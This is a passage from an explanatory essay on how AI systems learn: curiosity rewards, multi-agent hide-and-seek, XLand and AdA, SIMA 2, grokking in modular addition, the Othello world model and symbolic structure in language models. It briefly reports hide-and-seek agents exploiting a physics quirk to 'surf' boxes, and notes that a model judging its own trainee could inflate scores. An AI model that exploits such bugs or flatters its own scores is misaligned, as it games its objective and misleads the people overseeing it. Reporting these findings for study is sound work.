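and can't tell whether the music causes the flashing. If the baby then finds a lever that starts the music alone, and the toy doesn't flash, the baby has learned that

$$P(\text{flash} \mid do(\text{music})) = 0,$$

where $do$ means that someone made the event happen instead of waiting for it. A watcher could learn the same thing by seeing another child pull the lever, so acting isn't strictly necessary. But the watcher has to wait until somebody happens to do the right experiment.

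In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein compared acting with watching. In each pair of kittens, one walked around while a carousel carried the other along the same path, so both saw much the same things. The carried kittens were much worse at using vision to guide their movements.

In 2005, the psychologist Linda Smith and the computer scientist Michael Gasser drew six lessons for AI from babies: use several senses at once, develop gradually, have a body in a physical world, explore, learn from other people, and learn a language. A baby who shakes a rattle sees, hears and feels the same event, so each sense can help train the others without labels. Babies also find problems to learn from by exploring. If a ribbon connects a baby's leg to a mobile, the baby soon discovers that kicking moves the mobile, although nobody set that as a task.

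### Rewarding progress instead of surprise

Random exploration is slow in a large world, so some researchers reward agents for finding things out. The simplest way is to reward prediction error, which sends the agent towards whatever it predicts badly. But an agent that finds a television showing random static will keep watching it, because static never becomes predictable.

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Frédéric Kaplan and Verena Hafner proposed rewarding learning progress instead. In simplified form, the reward for an activity is

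$$r_t = \bar e_{t-\tau} - \bar e_t,$$

where $\bar e_t$ is the agent's recent average prediction error in that activity and $\bar e_{t-\tau}$ is the average a little earlier. Some invented numbers show the difference:

| Activity | Earlier error | Error now | Reward for surprise | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching static | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Flicking a familiar switch | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
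| Rolling a ball | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Stacking blocks | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

An agent rewarded for surprise keeps watching static because static stays unpredictable. If the reward is for improving its predictions, the agent rolls the ball instead. Once its predictions about the ball stop improving, the reward disappears and the agent tries something else. By then it may know enough about objects to make progress with blocks. The agent creates its own curriculum this way, whereas Elman had to write one for his network.

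In 2007, the three researchers tested this idea on a robot dog on a baby's play mat. The robot began with undirected movements and progressed to biting the toy it could bite and hitting the one that swung. Nobody set this order, but the designers supplied the biting and hitting movements and the sensors that detected whether the robot had bitten something or made it swing. Dupoux and colleagues note that researchers have since used internal rewards mostly in video games, and much less in robots.

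### Tool use through competition

Competition can also produce a curriculum that nobody writes, because each side's new strategy gives the other side a new problem. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) tested this at OpenAI with a simulated game of hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved among walls, boxes and two ramps, and could grab objects or lock them in place. At each step, hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each round, and neither side received a reward for using boxes or ramps.

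At first the agents only ran and chased. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. About 75 million rounds later, the seekers learned to use ramps to jump in. The hiders took only another 10 million rounds to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before building.

The researchers expected no new strategies after that, but after 380 million rounds in total, the seekers were using the locked ramps to climb onto boxes and "surf" them to the shelters. A quirk in the simulation let an agent push itself along while standing on a box and holding it. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes first.

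Tool use emerged here, since the reward didn't specify it, but the designers had made it much easier to discover. Agents could grab or lock an object with a single action, and they received the exact positions of visible objects instead of having to find them in an image. Fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the game's layout less. Changing the minimum number of long boxes, or which agents could unlock them, could make learning far slower.

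Baker and colleagues then trained the agents further on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects. They compared these agents with untrained agents and with agents trained to seek out rarely visited situations.

| New task | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both |
| Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
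| Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as untrained agents, but slightly slower to learn |
| Remember how many boxes went behind each wall | Slightly worse than novelty-seeking agents |

Agents that were expert at building shelters therefore had no head start in building one around a cylinder. The researchers suggest that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. In the last task, a test of object permanence, agents with long experience of hiding behind objects also had no clear advantage.

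Another advantage of competition over novelty-seeking was that nobody had to specify what was interesting. Novelty-seeking agents moved boxes around a lot when the researchers counted only new box positions as novel, but much less when novelty included everything the agents could observe. Rewarding learning progress might have worked better, but the researchers didn't test it.

### Training on vast families of tasks

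If training on one game produces skills specific to that game, an obvious remedy is to train on many games. Researchers call a system open-ended if it keeps generating new challenges that an agent can learn from. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) argues that training in such systems helps agents generalise.

DeepMind's XLand was an early large example. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes software that builds three-dimensional worlds from tiles and forms goals from simple relations such as "near", "on", "seeing" and "holding". A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or to be near the yellow one while seeing an opponent. The agent receives its goal as a combination of these relations and earns a point for every step at which the goal is satisfied.

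Training on a fixed mixture of tasks didn't work well enough, so the software kept changing the mixture as the agents improved. The final agent, trained on 700,000 games, scored some reward on every held-out level that a person could solve, including Capture the Flag, which it had never played. When it had no ready solution, it often moved objects around until it detected that it had reached its goal. Another half-hour of training on a new task could improve its score drastically, while agents trained on that task from scratch often failed completely.

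This is much broader transfer than in hide-and-seek. But "some reward" is a low bar when the agent can score on any of a game's 900 steps. The new games also used relations the agent had already practised. In XLand's notation, hide-and-seek is "see the opponent" for one player and "don't let the opponent see me" for the other. The agent learned to handle new combinations of relations, but the designers had already chosen a useful set of relations to combine.

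The next version added hidden rules. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might replace both with a purple cube, and the agent might have to discover this itself. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained an agent called AdA on tasks drawn from more than $10^{40}$ possibilities. AdA had several attempts of 10 to 40 seconds at each task. The world reset to the same state before each attempt, but AdA kept its memory of earlier ones.

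During testing, the team froze AdA's weights, so it could improve only by using that memory. On unfamiliar tasks written by hand, AdA tried things out, found a solution and refined it within minutes, about as fast as trained human players, so its training had partly taught it how to learn.

AdA also depended on a carefully designed training process and architecture. Software selected tasks near the limit of AdA's ability, partly by checking whether it did better than an agent that did nothing. For the first four billion steps, AdA also learned from a smaller agent the team had already trained. Networks with attention-based memory could adapt to these tasks, but an ordinary recurrent network couldn't. The designers didn't reward experimentation directly, but they filled the world with tasks that an agent could hardly solve without it.

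### Adding experience to a pretrained model

Many recent agents start from a model that has already learned from human text and images. In *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's SIMA Team trained a Gemini model to play video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. Most of its game data came from people playing. The agent then practised by reinforcement learning on tasks set by software or people.

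Before this training, two Gemini models completed only 3.2% and 7.0% of the tasks in ten environments, even after considerable work on the prompts. The team concluded that current pretraining on language and images doesn't produce competent action in such worlds. That counts against the idea that passive learning on a large enough scale can teach every skill, at least for 2025 models.

After training, the agent could complete 26 of 50 kinds of task in Minecraft, which the team had kept out of its game training. Its predecessor, which wasn't built on Gemini, could complete two. People who had never played Minecraft succeeded about 19% of the time on their first attempts at a sample of these tasks, so the tasks weren't easy. However, Gemini had probably learned a lot about Minecraft from the internet.

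The team also let the agent teach itself ASKA, a Viking survival game that was new to it. One copy of Gemini suggested tasks, another watched each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, and the agent trained on its own scored attempts. The agent initially passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but eventually passed them all, with a higher average score than experienced human players.

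These scores came from the same kind of judge that had supplied the reward, so part of the gain could reflect Gemini's biases as a judge. A separate run provided better evidence. The self-taught agent, following a person's instructions, got much further in the game and built a shelter within an hour. In another experiment, practice in computer-generated cities improved the agent's performance on most tasks in computer-generated natural landscapes, though these tasks mainly involved navigating to a target.

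SIMA 2 shows that experience can extend a general system's skills to places it hasn't seen. It is poor evidence that experience alone produces general skills, because the agent, the choice of tasks and the reward all drew on what Gemini had learned from human text.

Like XLand, *CrossEnv* (2026) tested agents on new combinations of familiar parts, but the transfer it reports is narrower. Its agents trained on automatically generated tasks that each involved several digital environments. At all three model sizes tested, this training improved performance on combinations of familiar environments that had never appeared together in training. Training on short workflows also helped the two larger models with longer ones, but the smallest model got worse at longer workflows late in training.

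### A robot that learns to count

Experiments with robots can test whether having a body helps in learning abstract concepts such as number. In *Minimal Embodiment Enables Efficient Learning of Number Concepts in Robot*, Shangguan, Di Nuovo and Cangelosi (2026) used a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. The arm moved to each of up to ten balls in turn, taking one picture per ball and recording its joint positions.

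The "embodied" network received the pictures and joint positions in order and learned both to name the number of balls and to predict the joint positions. Two other networks received only pictures. One received the last picture of each sequence, and the other averaged its descriptions of all the pictures in a sequence. All three learned from the correct counts.

| Training sequences | Visual layers at the start | Embodied (%) | Last picture only (%) | All pictures, averaged (%) |
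|---|---|---|---|---|
| 94 | Random | 90.1 | 75.4 | 77.9 |
| 94 | Pretrained on photographs | 96.8 | 60.6 | 61.0 |
| 946 | Random | 100.0 | 97.6 | 96.3 |
| 946 | Pretrained on photographs | 100.0 | 91.6 | 91.9 |

In the study's main comparison, the embodied network scored 96.8% and the alternative scored 60.6%. Much of that gap comes from pretraining, which helped the embodied network and harmed the others. Without pretraining the gap was about 15 points, and with ten times as much data it nearly disappeared.

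The researchers then shuffled the joint positions between sequences so they no longer matched the pictures. The embodied network still scored 90.2% without pretraining. Shangguan and colleagues conclude that the benefit didn't come from information about movement. They think having to predict movement acted as an inductive bias that encouraged the network to organise its internal activity in a useful way.

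A simpler possibility is that the embodied network learned to count the pictures without looking at the balls. A sequence with seven balls always contained seven pictures, and only the embodied network was recurrent, so only it processed the pictures one at a time, whereas averaging hides how many there were. Giving a recurrent network the pictures without any joint positions would test this explanation.

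The embodied network learned small numbers before large ones, as children do, even when each round of training began with the large numbers. But 405 of the 1,188 sequences showed a single ball and only 40 showed ten, so frequency may explain the order. The researchers also set the robot's path, so it couldn't choose its data. The study therefore doesn't test the advantage of controlling one's own movement, which Held and Hein's walking kittens had.

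### Who decides what a machine learns

In all these experiments except the one with the robot dog, people or separate software decided what the agent would practise. Dupoux and colleagues argue that the same is true of AI in general, where engineers collect the data, choose the objectives and decide when a model should imitate, predict or practise. Once people start using the model, it learns "essentially nothing". A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, can switch between trying things at random, copying another child and pausing to think.

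AdA's improvement over a few attempts seems to be a counterexample, and language models can also adapt to information in a prompt. Dupoux and colleagues regard adaptation during use as a minor variation on an otherwise rigid system. Their view is fair if learning means acquiring lasting skills, because AdA lost everything it had learned during a task when it moved on to a new one.

One proposed architecture has three parts. System A learns by observation and builds a model of the world. System B learns by acting. System M, for "meta-control", monitors simple signals, such as prediction error, tiredness or the presence of a face, rather than processing images or movements itself. It uses these signals to control which data go where and which part should learn. When predictions are poor, it might make System B explore. During rest, it could disconnect the senses and replay memories.

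System M's rules would be fixed from birth. To find them, Dupoux and colleagues suggest imitating evolution:

$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \mathcal{L}\big(\text{life}(\phi, \text{Env})\big).$$

Here $\phi$ is an artificial genome that specifies System M and the initial state of Systems A and B. The agent lives and learns in the environment $\text{Env}$, and $\mathcal{L}$ scores its whole life, where lower is better. Engineers would write only the scoring formula and the environments. Each life provides one data point about a genome, so the search might need millions of simulated lives. Nobody has built the proposed system, and the proposal's authors think broad, fully autonomous learning is "probably decades away".

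Building it wouldn't settle the dispute between nativists and empiricists in advance, since the search could favour genomes that contain a concept of an object or ones that contain only good ways of learning. But researchers could learn which kind had evolved by inspecting the winning genomes.

Silver and Sutton are more optimistic in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents to learn continuously over years, act through computers and instruments, and plan with their own models of the world. Rewards would come from measured results, such as a user's heart rate or exam marks, rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. Silver and Sutton think today's technology, with the right algorithms, is already a good enough foundation, and they don't call for an evolved controller.

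Silver and Sutton's best example of learning by acting is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs, generated 100 million more by interacting with a proof-checking system, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But a proof checker immediately determines whether a proof is correct, while an agent that recommends exercise may wait months for ambiguous results. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier agents worked in simulations with clear rewards but not in the open-ended real world. They suggest using a second network to combine measurements into a reward based on the user's goal, and to adjust that reward when the user is dissatisfied. People would still supply much of the agent's objective, but far less of its knowledge.

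Silver's new laboratory, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to start without human data. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a system that would learn everything through its own experience, from basic movements to major intellectual discoveries, with no pretraining. If such a system acquired general skills, researchers could not attribute them to human text, as they can with SIMA 2. They would still have to ask how much of those skills its designers had built into the environment and the reward.

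## What trained networks represent inside

Skilled behaviour, such as the hide-and-seek agents' shelter-building, can come from a reusable representation or from habits that work only in familiar situations. The behaviour alone often doesn't reveal which, so researchers have to look inside the network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that predicts every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the moves so far in a table, yet contains nothing worth calling a model of the game.

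### Reading and editing a network's activity

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some feature of the world from those numbers. Pandey and colleagues' linear readout was a probe. If $h$ is the list of activations, a linear probe computes a score for each possible answer,

$$\text{score}_i = w_i \cdot h,$$

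and picks the answer with the highest score. The weights $w_i$ also define a direction in the space of activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations, for example by adding a multiple of $w_i$, and then let the network continue. If the network uses the feature, its output should change to match.

In an early example of both methods, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found a single unit whose activity showed whether a review was positive. The network wrote positive reviews when they fixed that unit at 1 and negative ones when they fixed it at 0.

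The second step matters because a successful probe proves little by itself. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg list conditions that a representation should meet before anyone calls it a world model:

| Condition | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A simple function, such as a weighted sum, gets the state of the world from the activations | The probe worked out the answer itself |
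| Learned | No equally simple function gets it from the raw input | The data already contained the answer |
| Emergent | No equally simple function gets it from the output | The training task asked for the answer directly |
| Causal | Changing the representation changes the output predictably | The network ignores the information |

A probe that finds geography in a language model may be finding something that was already in the data rather than something the model learned. Texts tend to mention neighbouring places together, so counts of which words appear near each other contain a rough map of the world. One check is to run the same probe on a network with random weights, as Pandey and colleagues did.

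In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3.2 model sentences such as "The cup is above the table", and their linear probes recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. But the probes may have detected the word "above" rather than a representation of where the cup is. The researchers also tested whether the directions for "above" and "left" add up to the direction for "diagonally above and left". The sum was off by an average of 67 degrees in the full activations, but by only 6 degrees after they reduced the activations to the few dimensions that varied most. This additive structure may be real, but it accounts for only a small part of the model's activations.

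Li, Viégas and Wattenberg allow a world model to be "local", working only for some kinds of input, and they suspect that general-purpose systems have only local ones. Their definition also requires a network to represent only the current state of the world, not how that state changes, so it is weaker than what many researchers mean by a world model.

### Addition on a circle

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining how a network works in the case of modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes between 4 and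 6. The training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

The network soon got every training pair right but did badly on pairs it hadn't been trained on, as it would if it had memorised the answers. Its accuracy on those other pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

When the team took the trained network apart, they found that it turned each number into an angle. For a number $a$, it computed $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number. It then combined the two inputs using identities from school trigonometry:

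$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Finally, it scored every possible answer $c$ with

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc).$$

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. The method works for every pair, including those the network never trained on.

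One value of $k$ isn't enough in practice. With $k=14$, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, close to the right answer's 1, because $14 \times 8 = 112$ is almost one full turn of 113 steps. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With $k=35$, the same wrong answer scores −0.990. If all five counted equally, the right answer would total 5 and the wrong one about 1.4. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes similar networks as taking a majority vote.

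Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by removing parts of the network's output. The network's error rose sharply when they removed any of the five frequencies and fell by 70% when they removed everything else. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg cite this kind of network as a case where a simple internal model might completely determine the output. They don't expect anyone to find such a case in ChatGPT.

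The researchers also used these interventions to track the network's change from memorising to calculating. At each stage of training, they removed the five frequencies and measured the error on the training pairs. Removing the frequencies should barely increase this error if the network had only memorised those pairs. This effect began to grow after about 1,400 passes, long before accuracy improved on the other pairs. The network had learned the trigonometric method by about 9,400 passes, and it then lost its remaining memorised answers. As in Saxe and colleagues' linear networks, a sudden improvement in behaviour followed a long period of gradual learning.

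The network switched from memorising to the trigonometric method because of weight decay, a training setting that keeps shrinking the weights. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than a memorised list does, so the network ends up using it. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this explanation also correctly predicted that a network could "ungrok", or go back to memorising.

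The designers trained the network to add, so only its method, which uses circles and trigonometry, emerged without being specified. The same is true of TAPNext's tracking techniques. The designers also supplied the pressure towards small weights, a general bias that contains no information about numbers.

### A board that nobody described

A network that learned the board game Othello bears more directly on whether experience alone can produce a model of a world. Players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show who owns which square.

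Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in the board game Othello from only the list of previous moves. Each square was represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and the network received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games can't explain this, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

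The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates above 20%, not much better than on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small networks themselves, had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% on an untrained network. Even so, the probe rather than the model may have computed the board, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

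Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They used a linear probe to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of whether it was black or white. The probe got up to 99.6% of squares right.

Simple arithmetic shows why the question made such a difference. Let $m$ be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let $t$ be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then

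$$c = m \times t,$$

where +1 means black. No weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ can reproduce this product, so a linear probe can fail to find colour in a network that represents ownership perfectly. The earlier nonlinear probes had probably done the last multiplication themselves.

The linear probe's 99.6% accuracy needs a baseline, because much of the board can be predicted from who played where, without working out which discs changed colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated the score achievable while ignoring those changes. The probe closed 92% of the gap between that score and a perfect one, so the network must keep track of the changes too.

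Both teams also edited the network's internal representation of the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the owner of one disc by adding the probe's direction to the activations, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Li and colleagues had found that such edits worked even for positions that no legal game could reach. The network therefore uses its representation of the board, which meets all four conditions in the table.

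The network's representation of the board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of a game, the network sometimes determined the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board became readable. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg suspect that it also uses shortcuts that work when few squares are empty.

The result also depends on the training games. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested a version trained on real championship games, as Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) recount in *From States to Dynamics*. It treated the same position differently when different moves had led to it, and it produced mostly invalid games after the researchers replaced a few of its moves with other legal ones. Random games seem to have taught the rules better, despite their worse play, because they covered a wider range of positions. There were only about 140,000 championship games, and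 experts avoid many positions that random players reach.

In the newest follow-up, Cao and colleagues tested whether the network trained on random games represents the rules as well as the board. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and distinguish three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing out of turn. The researchers also built a detector that needs no labelled examples, based on how far the activations shift from one move to the next. Given one legal and one illegal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

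This is weaker evidence than the edited boards. The network's task was to predict legal moves, so finding that it represents which moves are legal is less surprising than finding that it represents the board. Cao and colleagues leave causal tests of the rule representations to future work.

The AI researcher Andrew Ng has cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, to some degree, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network learned a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves, but argues that calling this a world model doesn't justify any broader claim. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, support that caution with Douglas Hofstadter's imaginary computer made of falling dominoes, which tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls because 641 is prime, but someone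 could track every domino without seeing that explanation.

In the Othello experiment, a general network trained only to predict the next symbol came to represent a board that nobody had described to it. Gupta and Pruthi make a good case that understanding involves more than tracking states, but the result is still evidence about learning.

### How a network could represent who chases whom

An Othello board has fixed squares, but a sentence can put almost any noun in almost any position. If a network represented a sentence by adding together the lists of numbers for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would get the same total, although they mean different things. Cognitive scientists use the term "binding problem" for the difficulty of recording which word has which role. It is closely related to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought.

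Smolensky's tensor products, mentioned earlier, are one solution. They give each word a vector (a list of numbers) and each role another, multiply every number in one by every number in the other, and add up the resulting tables. A small example shows how this works. Let

$$\text{cats} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{dogs} = \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}, \quad \text{subject} = (1, 1), \quad \text{object} = (1, -1).$$

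Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}(1,1) + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}(1,-1) = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3&-3\\1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

"Dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&3\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\2&-2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4&2\\3&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

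The two sentences now have different representations, and it is easy to recover the words. To find the subject of the first sentence, multiply its table by the subject vector and divide by 2:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}4&-2\\3&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix} = \text{cats}.$$

The numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1 encode a subject and an object, but this isn't apparent from looking at them. A network could have this kind of structure without its designers noticing.

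McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for it with a method called DISCOVER. They start with a guess about the roles, such as "third letter from the left", and fit a formula to the network's internal vectors $E$:

$$E \approx W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the vector for a word or letter, $r_i$ is the vector for its role, and $\otimes$ is the multiplication in the example. $W$ and $b$ stretch, rotate and shift the result. The researchers then replace the network's own vectors with those from the formula. If the rest of the network still gives the right answers, the formula has captured the information that the rest of the network uses.

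They first tried this on small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of up to six letters. The networks had four architectures, none designed to use tensor products. When each role combined a letter's positions from the left and from the right, average accuracy with the substitute vectors was 97.3% in the worst of the 12 cases and above 99% in the rest. Formulas that ignored order or defined each letter's role by its neighbours did badly. The neighbour formula had 729 roles to fit, compared with 21 for the successful one, so having many adjustable numbers isn't enough to make a formula succeed.

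### Symbolic structure in language models

McCoy and colleagues then tested seven language models, using each model's vector for the full stop at the end of a sentence or list. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the sentence from this vector, then checked whether it could do so from a substitute produced by a formula. Formulas with suitable roles again worked well, and worked perfectly for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". Because the decoder was separate from the models, these results show that the models' vectors contain such structure, but not that the models use it.

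The researchers tested the behaviour of one of the seven models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, on six kinds of task, including arithmetic, logic puzzles, short computer programs and turning sentences into the passive. They replaced its vectors for the variable part of each input at every layer, but left the instructions alone. Its accuracy fell by at most 2.36 percentage points on any task.

They also edited parts of the structure. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" describing the object and added the one for "polite" describing the subject. In 98% of such cases, the model answered as if the adjective had moved, as in "The polite economists stopped the tourists". When they changed the 3 to an 8 in a sum such as $-2 + 3 \times -4$, the model's answer usually changed from −14 to −34. Across 31 types of edit, the average success rate was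 90.3%.

To test whether the model simply has separate entries for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", the researchers left some combinations out when fitting their formula. For instance, the examples might include "scientist", but never as a subject. The formula usually still produced vectors that worked for the missing combinations, though not reliably for GPT-OSS's arithmetic. It could do this only if the model combines words and roles in a regular way. The model had probably met these combinations in its training, so the test doesn't show whether it can handle combinations that are new to it.

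These results undermine the claim that a neural network can represent structured thoughts only if somebody builds symbols into it. They don't prove that the networks are symbol systems, because a formula can approximate a network closely without being what the network computes, and some edits failed. McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are close to being symbol systems but not quite there. Part of their evidence is that the decoder for GPT-OSS's middle layer reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the model's own vectors but 96% from the substitutes. The formula seems to be a less noisy version of what is in the model. What the formula leaves out may be just noise, or it may help the model with the many parts of language that don't follow neat rules.

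The researchers also had to propose the roles, and in GPT-OSS the best ones were specific to each task. Success with a detailed set of roles doesn't show that the network uses every detail. It also doesn't show which of several related formats the network uses, because tensor products can imitate all the main alternatives. The method describes the finished vectors but doesn't explain how the network produces them or how training led to them.

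### Whether different networks arrive at the same representation

If representations come from experience, networks with different designs should develop similar ones when they learn from the same data. Two results fit this prediction. DISCOVER succeeded with four architectures, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with several other language models and found that they learned similar features of the board.

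Modular addition allows a stricter comparison, because researchers know in detail the method networks use for it. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, varied the learning rule on the same task. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same angle-based method. One of these rules replaces the usual error gradient with signals from a feedback controller, so the result doesn't depend on standard gradient descent. The rules differed in how many units the network used, with the effective number ranging from about 154 to 254 in a layer of 256. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image generator also learned to add numbers in pictures using periodic features and the same trigonometric identities.

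But *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) found a second method. The "clock" method multiplies sines and cosines, as in the identities above. The "pizza" method places both numbers on a circle, takes their midpoint and works out the answer from the slice it falls in. This method doesn't need to multiply its inputs, so it may be easier for ordinary network units to learn.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of a single, more abstract method, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the theorem, certain sets of remainders identify a number. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. In the network, each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of candidates. With $k=14$, the candidates are about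 eight apart, and the other frequencies pick out the right one.

Whether the networks converge depends partly on how abstractly one describes them. Almost any two successful networks look alike if one describes them loosely enough, since they give the same answers. The convergence is still informative here, because the shared method is specific and a memorised list would also have fitted the training data. But it doesn't explain why training favours that method. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not find periodic features just because they can do modular addition.

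For large models, the best-known claim of this kind is the "Platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Using captioned pictures, they tested whether the pictures a vision model represents as similar have captions that a language model also represents as similar. The overlap was greater for more capable models. Huh and colleagues suggest that models are converging on a shared description of reality. But the overlap reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and they acknowledge that it is unclear whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

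Such similarities may also come from how the models are built and trained. Large models have similar architectures and learn from much the same internet data, and captions describe what people chose to photograph. The similarities may therefore reflect the habits of the people who produced the data as well as the structure of the world.

### Structure from the people who wrote the data

McCoy and colleagues raise the same concern about their own results. Language models learn from text, arithmetic and computer code written by people who use symbols, so symbolic structure may emerge only when the training data already have it. The small networks were not trained on human text, but their tasks, such as reversing a list, were symbolic by design. The Othello games likewise came from a program that followed the rules exactly.

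A network that recovers structure from symbolic data hasn't invented that structure, which limits what the experiments show about where symbols come from. But recovering it is still learning, since the network started with random weights and had to build its own representations of words and roles. Children also learn language from people who already use symbols, so they might not need to invent the structure either.

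The amount of data is a bigger obstacle to applying these results to children. McCoy and colleagues accept that the amount of language a human receives might not be enough without some innate disposition towards symbols. Researchers could test this by applying DISCOVER to networks trained on about as much language as a child receives, such as those in the BabyLM Challenge. If those networks did well on grammar tests but showed no sign of words bound to roles, a nativist could reasonably argue that children start with something the networks lack.

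## Whether learned knowledge is reused in new situations

A network can represent something accurately and still use that representation for only one purpose. The Othello network uses its internal board to predict legal moves, but that doesn't show whether it could also use the board to work out who is winning. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation "inert" if it is present during a task but has no effect on the answer, and "flexibly deployable" if it affects answers even in situations unlike the one that produced it.

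An innate concept of an object would apply to every cup and toy an infant meets, even unfamiliar ones. Learned representations must apply about as widely to do the same job. It is often unclear why a network fails on a new task. It may never have learned the relevant knowledge, or it may have learned it but be unable to access it in the new setting. The test may also have left out something that any learner would need.

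### Combining familiar words

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of familiar parts correctly. Suppose a learner has seen the first three of these commands and has to work out the fourth:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| walk | WALK |
| walk twice | WALK WALK |
| jump | JUMP |
| jump twice | ? |

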